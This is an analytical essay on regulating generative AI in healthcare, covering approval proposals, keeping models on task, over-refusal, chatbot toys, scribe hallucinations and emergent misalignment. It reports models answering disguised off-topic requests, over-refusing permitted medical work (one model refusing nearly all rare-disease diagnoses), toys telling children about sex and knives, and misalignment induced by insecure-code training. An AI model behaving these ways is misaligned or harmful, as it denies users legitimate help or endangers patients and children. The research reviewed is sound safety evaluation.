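The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. Neil Lawrence, who chaired its technology group, explained that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and change after deployment, so "we can't rely on a single point of approval". The public would be able to search for safety information and incidents involving a particular device, and the MHRA would get stronger powers, including the power to issue fines.

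Some of the recommendations concern products that no outside body now checks. HTN reports that many makers classify their own AI software as Class I, the lowest risk class, so regulators have a limited understanding of its risks and benefits. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration, and it wants to update the definition of a medical device. A scribe that only summarises might still fall outside the updated definition, in which case it would not need learner plates.

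The published summaries are less clear about general-purpose models. The MHRA's announcement refers to staged authorisation for "new AI models" but discusses monitoring and public information for "AI-enabled medical devices". Neither it nor HTN's account mentions separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. If the Commission means models inside particular products, its plan is close to Bergman's. If it means that many products could share one model's authorisation, the plan would face the problem that good results in one product may not carry over to another.

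The plan also depends on hospitals having staff to supervise the AI products. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The Commission wants contracts to divide responsibilities more clearly, so that frontline staff don't carry them all. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations.

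### The response to the American paper

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received more than 500 comments from patients, health care providers and device companies. Few people seem to object to matching scrutiny to risk. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, called for risk-based oversight in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes and calls them "a meaningful conceptual advance", but wants the FDA to refine them and to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the framework. It warns that a badly calibrated system could delay products or discourage investment. Its worry about delay is predictable, since its members include companies that make and pay for these products, but it may still be valid.

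#### Exams and practice

A good exam score may be weaker evidence of competence in software than in a person, because human abilities tend to occur together. A candidate who can explain heart failure will almost certainly notice that her patient is a child, so examiners don't have to test that. A language model might answer a question about heart failure perfectly and then overlook the child's age because it appeared early in a long conversation. Matching the median human candidate, as Bergman requires, may therefore show less than it seems to.

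Bergman and the FDA both accept that exams aren't enough, so each adds a stage with real or realistic patients. Bergman would also make hospitals test products on their own patients. He concludes from the Epic Sepsis Model, software for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

An exam could still be useful for rejecting products. If an app tells actors describing classic heart attack symptoms to rest, nobody needs a trial with patients to know that it isn't ready. Regulators could find out whether high scores predict good care by publishing the benchmark results of 20 triage products next to the results of their clinical confirmation. If the products with the best scores also did best with patients, later products might need less clinical evidence. Otherwise, the FDA would have to change the exam or rely on it less.

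#### Legal authority

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and expect confusion among regulators. US states license doctors, while the FDA reviews devices. A product that examines patients and prescribes for them resembles both a doctor and a device, so a state might claim that it needs a licence even after the FDA has cleared it.

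This objection looks fairly weak for testing before sale. Lenz thinks the paper's premarket ideas fit the FDA's existing processes, and that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. On that reading, the comparison with doctors is mostly a way of choosing tests, and the FDA doesn't have to license anyone. But Lenz worries that the new terms may cause confusion, and that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set the design requirements that determine the pass marks.

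The objection is stronger for monitoring after sale, which Lenz says may require new powers, and stronger still for a true licence. Bergman and his co-authors ask Congress for a statute, partly because only Congress can override state law. Until Congress acts, states will make their own rules. Penn LDI reports that Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

#### Who carries the risk

The paper's most contentious question may be whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. If it did, some patients would use products that regulators know less about, and those patients would bear the harm from any faults the monitoring found.

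Innolitics favours less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a product in one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before its product reaches the market. Innolitics has clients who would benefit from this change, and it has lobbied the FDA for it since 2024. Its point about unpredicted failures is good, but it is a stronger argument for adding monitoring than for removing tests.

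How much harm occurs before anyone notices depends on the monitoring. Suppose 1,000 people a day use the triage app, 20 have an emergency, and the app misses two of them. Clinicians who review a random 50 conversations a day will find one missed emergency every ten days on average. If they need five to be confident that something is wrong, that will take about 50 days, during which the app will misdirect about 100 people. Reviewers could detect the problem much sooner by tracking which users turned up in hospital after the app told them to stay at home. The insurer would need hospital records to do this, and someone would have to be responsible for checking them. The FDA asks how to divide monitoring work among makers, hospitals, clinicians and others, and whether software could do some of it.

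Supporters of earlier release can reply that waiting for evidence also harms people. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, lists delays to new lifesaving devices as a hazard of poor regulation, alongside failure to prevent mass injuries. This reply holds only if the product is good, and the evidence that would show that is missing. It is most persuasive when patients have no other care and there are few early users.

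Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows later data to fill some gaps in evidence, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. It might be less reluctant if a clinician could step in while the evidence was still limited. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes a device called Unpacked, which checks each reply from its language model before speaking it and keeps a supervising clinician informed in real time. Innolitics says the device got through FDA review with prospective clinical testing as well as a monitoring plan, so its maker didn't use supervision to replace premarket evidence.

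This kind of supervision, like a trainee doctor's, requires enough supervisors. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that it isn't realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output of an AI system. Bergman's rural clinic would gain the most from getting a product early but would have the fewest doctors to supervise it.

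## Whether a narrow label keeps the model to its task

If a product never did anything beyond its stated use, reviewers could probably test only that use. A medical scribe that only wrote down what people said would not need a test of its diagnostic skill, even if its model could discuss medicine in depth. How much reviewers need to test therefore depends largely on how firmly a maker can restrict the model.

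A product can leave its task in several ways. Suppose a clinic's website has an assistant that books appointments. It might move a woman's appointment and add, unprompted, that she could halve her blood pressure tablets in the meantime. It might answer a man who asks in good faith about his own tablets because the assistant is available and his doctor isn't. Or it might write an essay for a student who words his request to get it to do so.

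Regulators treat these cases differently. Under the British guidance, neither misuse nor unintended output by itself gives a product a new purpose, but the maker should design against misuse it could reasonably foresee. The maker could easily foresee the man's question, if it counts as misuse at all, whereas the student is mostly responsible for the essay.

### From a warning to fixed code

The weakest restriction is a warning, such as a line under the chat window that says the assistant does not give medical advice. It does not change the output and relies on the woman to ignore the suggestion about her tablets. Gary Weissman, who studies AI in medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that most language models carry disclaimers against using them to guide clinical decisions, but that people do so anyway.

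The maker can write an instruction in the prompt telling the model to discuss only appointments. This costs almost nothing, and the maker can rewrite the instruction in an afternoon. But the model receives the instruction as text, along with the patient's message, and its answer depends on both. The maker can measure how often the model complies but can't guarantee that it will comply next time.

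Further training changes the model itself, using many examples of good answers and polite refusals, until it tends to produce such responses without an instruction. Its other abilities mostly remain. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* sees this as a problem for European device law, under which makers are expected to define and estimate their product's risks, because a model adapted to one medical task can still do many others. Training a model in a subject is also different from training it to hold back. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes an offline tool that suggests diagnoses to clinicians in poorly equipped settings, warns that a small model with further training will ordinarily answer a question about a newborn's antibiotic dose.

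A filter is separate software that checks the patient's message before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the patient. Some filters use a language model. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database, uses one to classify messages as on-topic or off-topic. It also instructs the answering model to state when the documentation doesn't cover a question. An off-topic answer reaches the user only if both safeguards fail, though they may fail together if similar models do both jobs.

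*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter trained only on proper requests, so nobody has to anticipate every improper one. It warns that the filter may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. For example, a filter trained on one clinic's messages might turn away patients who write in a dialect that rarely appears in them.

Other filters follow fixed rules. Before starting the model, Aletheia's code screens the clinician's question for five kinds of request, including children's doses and prescriptions. The screen checks for a request as well as a hazard, so a clinician can still mention a drug that the patient has already had. On 21 questions that the developers had held back for testing, it correctly stopped nine and passed 12. This is a good result, but the test was small, and a screen that missed one dangerous question in five would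 still have about a 13 percent chance of catching all nine.

*Aletheia* also argues that a refusal based on an instruction "cannot be evidenced to a regulator". This goes too far, because a tester can send a model 10,000 off-topic questions and count how many it answers. The better argument for fixed rules is that they keep working when the maker replaces the model, although they fail every time someone phrases a request in words they don't cover.

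A filter on users' questions can't stop the model from adding a dose that no one asked for. The product needs a filter on its output to do that. In a medical scribe, this filter would have to decide whether the conversation supports each sentence of the note, which is nearly as hard as writing the note.

The strongest restriction is to take the decision away from the model, as UpDoc does by having fixed code calculate the insulin dose. This guarantees the method of calculation, but the model could still pass on the wrong readings or say something unwise about other subjects. Scribes can't use this approach.

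### How well instructions hold

*Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would stay within the limits that keep decision-support software outside American medical device law. In each scenario, a simulated clinician entered the facts of a case, asked for advice, and asked again as the situation changed. The prompts included one or more examples of answers that would not make the software a device under the FDA's guidance. Because the same input can produce different outputs, the researchers ran every combination five times and recorded the proportion of answers that were device-like.

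Both models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, especially in emergencies. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, both steps a bystander could take. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested an intravenous line, which needs a trained clinician.

The emergency results partly reflect the FDA's position that clinicians can't properly review urgent advice, which makes all such advice device-like. A model could have complied only by withholding help from a clinician whose patient was dying, which few people would want. The study also doesn't measure what a model adds unprompted, because the simulated clinician asked for advice.

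Weissman concluded that it is "very hard to get LLMs to stay focused" on an approved use. He suggested developing better ways to restrict them or, alternatively, having the FDA authorise a model for general decision support without tying it to one use. He thought the second option would probably be easier, though he added that nobody yet knew how to ensure safety across such a broad scope.

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old models, and newer ones seem much easier to keep on task when a request has nothing to do with it. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote instructions for 21 narrow assistants, including a medical scheduler and a bank helper. The instructions set out each assistant's role and gave examples of what to answer and what to refuse. The researchers then sent three kinds of request: proper ones, plain exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions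 disguised as part of the task. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
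| Qwen3-235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The same instructions worked very differently on different models, even models from one developer. If a product maker had chosen Claude 3.5 Haiku over Opus 4.1 to save money, its assistant would have answered most plain off-topic questions under the same label.

One lapse can also lead to others. Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources helper, refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53 percent after it had answered a disguised one. A Mistral model's refusal rate on the plain questions hardly changed, though it refused far fewer of the disguised ones.

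Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after each message. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85 percent of the disguised questions, up from 4 percent, and still accepted nearly all proper requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 percent, up from 37 percent, but its acceptance of proper requests fell from 97 percent to 57 percent. A maker would have to test the reminder on its own model to know whether it would also cause the model to refuse many proper requests.

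Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 200 of them plainly off-topic. At GPT-5's rates, it would answer about three of the 200 and wrongly refuse about 93 of the 9,800 proper requests. For ordinary users, unnecessary refusals would be the more common problem. Someone who disguised an off-topic request would get an answer more than a third of the time.

These figures probably make medical products look better at staying on task than they are. An appointment assistant can easily recognise that an algebra question is outside its task. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should tell a patient to take her tablets before a blood test, and most of the difficult requests a clinical product receives will be like this. The assistants tested also consisted only of instructions to a model, without a product's filters, and developers have since released newer models.

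### Products that refuse too much

A product that refuses everything would never drift from its task, so a test of a restriction also has to count over-refusal, meaning refusals of proper requests. Qwen3-235B accepted 99 percent of proper requests from Lei and colleagues, but it was also the model that refused to write up many of the physiotherapy sessions in the rehabilitation trial.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. Fable 5 refused 17 percent of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 20 percent of questions about research abstracts. When asked to suggest diagnoses for rare diseases, it refused in 1,115 of 1,122 cases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused in none of those cases, and they refused at most 0.4 percent of the questions in the other text tests.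 On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 generally did at least as well as the others.

A better prompt might not have prevented the refusals in the rare-disease test. They contained no text, which suggests that a block stopped the model before it wrote anything. When the researchers resent the refused cases in more neutral wording, Fable 5 refused 91 percent of them again. A company building a rare-disease tool on Fable 5 would have needed another model or a change by Anthropic.

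Other tests of medical questions found hardly any refusals. According to *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06 percent of questions across nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent overall but 2 percent in Zulu. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 mental-health conversations, only two of 20 models refused any. Fable 5 refused 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6 percent, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care.

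Fable 5 refused about one conversation in 200 in one test and nearly every case in another. A general refusal rate is therefore of little use to a product maker, who needs the rate for its own task. For some tasks, the rate also varies widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports refusal rates from 0.6 to 94.9 percent across models given identical prompts about biological research. Three of the models refused more than half of the prompts that the testers wrote as legitimate requests.

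Results also vary when models play a more specific role. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated health attendant. On average they refused 11.9 percent of harmless instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3 percent.

Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes IatroBench, a benchmark that presented 22 clinical cases both as a patient's question and as a doctor's. In its leading example, a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. Some makers of products for patients would want the model to give that referral. But a maker that wants to help patients reduce a dose safely can't rely on tests whose questions are worded as if a doctor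 were asking.

A stated-use review should be able to find over-refusal fairly easily, because the refused requests, unlike drift, lie within the stated use.

### Toys built on chat models

Consumer groups have tested whether some finished products stay on task, and the best-known of these products are children's toys. Toy makers sell stuffed animals and small robots that use general chat models to hold conversations. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested four of these toys in 2025. Their makers marketed them for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, but some of the toys discussed sex in depth or told testers where a child could find matches or knives.

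Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, attracted the most attention of the toys. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Some conversations with Kumma lasted up to an hour. PIRG found that some companies had added guardrails, but these varied in quality and sometimes failed entirely.

The testers seem to have raised many of the subjects themselves. But PIRG said one toy kept "introducing new ideas we had not brought up" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025), which is drift even if the testers started the conversation.

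"Misuse" is also an odd word for the other questions, since a four-year-old who asks her talking bear where the matches are is using it as one would expect. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay made a similar point in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), calling it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm".

#### What the companies did

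OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy said it would withdraw Kumma for a safety audit. OpenAI said in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that GPT-5 had become much more reliable in long conversations. FoloToy resumed sales that same month. Futurism reported that customers could choose which model powered the bear, including OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. A safety test of Kumma with one model would therefore not cover bears that use a different one.

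PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny still gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo failed for the second time in a row, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first failure.

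Kumma's improvement suggests that makers can restrict a toy much better than FoloToy did in 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from FoloToy's own safeguards and how much from newer models.

Safeguards can also misfire. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reported that when the BBC asked a plush toy for three-year-olds a question about sex, the toy gave a crisis response about self-harm. This was probably a safety message meant for an older user in distress, but nobody could identify the toy's maker to ask.

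PIRG also checked how easily a toy maker could get access to a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. OpenAI has rules for every company that uses its models, but it seems to enforce them mainly after something goes wrong.

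#### Labels and toy safety rules

The recommended age is the most important label on a toy, but some age labels are hard to believe. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found cuddly toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertising showed children aged 3 to 8. Many listings on Amazon promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. These labels don't match how the toys are marketed, much as a scribe's modest description doesn't match its diagnostic feature.

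Toy safety rules traditionally cover hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and toxic paint, and they seem to have had little influence on what AI toys say. In the United States, the pressure on makers came mainly from OpenAI, campaigners and shops. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026 (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*).

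In Britain, campaigners found at least 28 AI toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government is investigating one of them, a plush bunny that gave sexualised answers. The government's findings may show whether British product law covers a toy's speech.

New American rules may directly target conversations with chatbot toys. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that California will pause sales of these toys for under-16s from 1 January. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners want states to ban them. A pause would make more sense if lawmakers thought existing rules did not cover the problem.

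### Measuring products as sold

Makers could answer much of the question by publishing how often their products, as sold, give out-of-scope responses. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing explicitly for out-of-scope advice, even when the advice is technically correct. The FDA's proposed scope benchmark would also count over-refusal as a failure.

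The figures would be most useful if they reported unprompted output, answers to good-faith questions and answers to deliberate tricks separately. A maker can fairly argue that it isn't to blame for every trick, but not that it isn't to blame for a diagnosis nobody asked for. The maker should also state the model version and how long the test conversations lasted, since a toy that behaves well for five minutes may not do so for an hour.

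For scribes, the most important figure is the rate of unprompted additions, because doctors don't normally ask a scribe questions. The tests of instructions and refusals all start from a request, so they can't measure this rate. Researchers would have to run a scribe on recorded consultations and mark every diagnosis or recommendation in the notes that nobody had mentioned. If they found none in 3,000 notes, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. At five minutes per note, the check would take a clinician 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, which is not much for a product that thousands of doctors use.

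## Whether product tests find faults that come from the model

A product can stay within its intended task and still do it badly because of a fault in its model. A product test may reveal the fault without showing that the model caused it, or miss it because nothing in the test triggers it. Speech recognition is a useful first example because researchers tested one popular model by itself while companies were building scribes on it.

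### What Whisper does with silence

OpenAI released Whisper, a general speech-recognition model, in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips through it in April and May 2023. The clips came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the clips twice, picked out transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said, and checked those by hand.

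Whisper invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. It usually transcribed the real words well, then added words the speaker hadn't said. When one person paused while retelling Cinderella, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" In a clip about a boy with an umbrella, it added that he had killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or false signs of authority such as invented web links.

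Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7 percent of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of clips from other speakers. The difference remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pauses probably explain much of it, since on average 41 percent of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 percent for other speakers. A scribe that did well in a test with fluent volunteers might therefore do worse in a stroke clinic.

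These rates fell after OpenAI updated Whisper. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because about two thirds of the clips had produced invented text in both of the spring runs. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favored its competitors.

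Later researchers gave speech models recordings with no speech in them, so any text the models produced was invented. The share of recordings for which one version, Whisper large-v3, produced text varied widely between tests. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports a rate of 40.3 percent from a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), by Aparin, Popov and colleagues, reports 86.88 percent, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports 99.97 percent on a collection of city sounds. The length of a recording affects the rate, and the choice of sounds probably does too.

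None of these figures is an error rate for consultations, which are mostly speech. Much of the invented text is also trivial. In *Calm-Whisper*, more than half of the recordings were transcribed as the single word "so", which a language model writing a clinical note would probably ignore.

Newer models from other companies have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 percent of the noise recordings it tested, and FunASR for 29.3 percent. The model proposed in the paper did so for 4.5 percent. The fault can also spread from one model to another. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on transcripts produced by Whisper. A scribe company that avoided Whisper because of its reputation could still choose a model trained on Whisper's transcripts.

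Aparin and colleagues cut large-v3's rate from 86.88 to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity, which slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech. A company can try this if it runs the model itself, but one that sends recordings to another company's computers has to filter the results or wait for an update.

### Whisper inside a medical scribe

In October 2024, Associated Press journalists Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that the company Nabla had built its scribe on OpenAI's Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article does not independently confirm that study.

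Nabla (2024) replied two days later. It had spent three years and $5 million collecting and labelling 7,000 hours of medical conversations, and had used them to train its own version of Whisper. Its software splits each draft note into individual facts and uses a language model to find support for each one in the transcript and the patient's background information. Professional human scribes evaluate every new version. The company had received feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians and said that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue".

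This reply supports the case for reviewing only the finished product. The bare model's 1.4 percent rate in 2023 is weak evidence of how often invented sentences remained after Nabla's extra training and checks and ended up in patients' records.

But the fact check can miss Whisper's errors because it compares the note with the transcript. If the speech model invents a medicine, the medicine is in the transcript, and the check finds support for it. Burke and Schellmann mention one such invention from the research, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Someone would need the recording to be sure that nobody had said a phrase like that, and Nabla did not keep recordings by default, for privacy reasons. Clinicians could choose to store one if their employer and the patient agreed, but otherwise the last protection was the doctor's memory of the visit.

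Nabla's human evaluators could have caught this kind of error if they listened to the audio and their test recordings included silences. A tester who knew that Whisper tends to make this error during silences would make sure of both. For example, she might include a recording of a visit in which nobody speaks for a minute while the doctor listens to a patient's chest.

### What testers find in the notes

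Testers can find many errors in a scribe without knowing anything about its models. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight consultations performed by actors to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. All seven made errors. Omissions made up 83.8 percent of the errors, factual mistakes 8.3 percent and hallucinations 7.8 percent. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). They gave a score of at least 4 to 18.8 percent of the hallucinations and 5.3 percent of the omissions. Omissions accounted for 60 percent of these severe errors because they were so common.

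Draper and colleagues also counted unprompted additions. No scribe added a test, but four of the seven each added one diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, usually benign enlargement of the prostate. Those four notes were about 7 percent of the 56, but all came from the same suggestive consultation about a man's prostate.

The four products may have made the same addition because they ran on the same model, which would fit the argument that a fault in one model can turn up in many products. But the man's symptoms may have pointed so clearly to an enlarged prostate that any model would have suggested it. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing which models the products used.

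Errors also turn up in notes about real patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe that drafted 7,545 notes, and they assessed 356 of them. Of those they assessed, 18 percent had omissions, 11.5 percent had hallucinations, and 5.3 percent contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One note told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which wasn't the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

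As in the British test, invented content tended to be more dangerous than missing content. The physicians gave one of the two highest severity scores to nine of the 41 hallucinations and seven of the 64 omissions. They judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so they may well have missed some errors.

Other studies report rates that look much lower because they count something else, such as sentences. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47 percent of the sentences were hallucinations, and 44 percent of those could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note had an independent 1.47 percent risk, 36 percent of notes would contain at least one hallucination, and a product brochure could truthfully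 report either rate.

How errors are marked can change the result even more. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Several rounds of searching produced 13,678 possible errors. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important enough, and 618 survived. Doctors who checked small samples of these agreed with 32 out of 33. But when the researchers changed only the instruction to the AI markers, the share of possible errors that the markers confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. With the same strict instruction, one model family flagged 27.8 percent of a sample of notes and the other flagged 54.8 percent.

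A product maker that picks its own marker can therefore largely determine its product's measured error rate. Regulators or hospitals could compare two scribes' scores only if both were tested with the same instruction, marker and definition of an error.

Judging a product also requires knowing how well people do the same task. UW Medicine reports that researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standard visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit. However, the clinicians may have taken more care because they were writing for a study than they would at the end of a full clinic.

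### What doctors catch

*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, found that the documents treat the clinician's review as the main protection against errors. It argues that this protection is unstable, partly because people tend to trust a machine's output and partly because the models change.

There is only indirect evidence on how well the checking works. At Davis, physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unedited. All of these could have been good notes, since assessors found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the notes they assessed. One physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another changed 69.3 percent, and differences between their patients are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

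*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using AI scribes. Forty-four percent of these users reported finding errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documents. Forty-one percent corrected nearly all their documents, while 16 percent corrected a tenth or fewer. The survey could not count errors that GPs never noticed, which stay in the record.

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic reported that its Dutch-language scribe had turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plant care" in one note, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Any doctor would spot these errors, and a tester could guess that they came from the speech-recognition model. The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about earlier cancer treatment. A doctor might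 write that line, so a tired cardiologist could easily sign it. Physicians quoted in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported wrong immunisation records, which look just like correct ones.

None of these studies measured how many errors got past the doctor. Researchers could measure this with simulated patients, by planting known errors in the draft notes and counting how many remained after the doctors signed them. The results would help a lot in deciding how accurate the scribe itself has to be.

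### Triage

A triage app can under-triage, giving patients less urgent advice than they need, or over-triage, giving them more urgent advice than they need. A test has to report both errors, since an app that sends everyone to hospital never under-triages.

An Australian official quoted a news report that one platform had directed 51.6 percent of emergencies to home care or a routine appointment. This under-triage rate is alarming, but it does not show whether the platform generally underestimated urgency or was bad at telling urgent cases from minor ones. The over-triage rate would help to distinguish the two. If the platform also sent many people with colds to hospital, a more cautious prompt wouldn't solve its problem.

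Recording the model version and including a comparator help show where a fault comes from. If the model alone recognised most of the emergencies that the product missed, the fault would probably lie in the product maker's prompt or in the questions the product asked. If the model missed them too, the maker might need another model. Nurses' answers to the same cases would show how hard the cases were.

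Medical studies often don't say which version of a model they tested. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on generative language models in health care. Of the randomised trials that named a model family, only half gave enough detail to identify the version, and 62% tested a family that its developer no longer updated. Randomised trials are normally the best medical evidence, but a product maker often can't tell from these trials whether a reported fault is in the model its product uses.

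### Side effects of training for one task

A product maker can also introduce a fault by training a model further. All of a model's answers depend on the same internal numbers, called weights, so training that adjusts them for one task can change the answers to unrelated questions.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises experiments from the same year in which Betley and colleagues trained well-behaved models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

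Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code alone was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not change this way either, which suggests that it mattered whether the flawed code seemed to have an honest purpose.

Others have since reproduced the main result in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 before the extra training, after training on secure code, and after training on insecure code. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers. Training on insecure code lowered the scores of all four.

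In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training worsened the models' answers to some questions more than others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity before that training. A tester with access to the original model might therefore be able to choose better questions than one with only the product. They also found that the training shifted internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions, which fits the explanation about shared weights.

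Inspecting the training data may not reveal the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, although a person reading them would have seen only harmless numbers.

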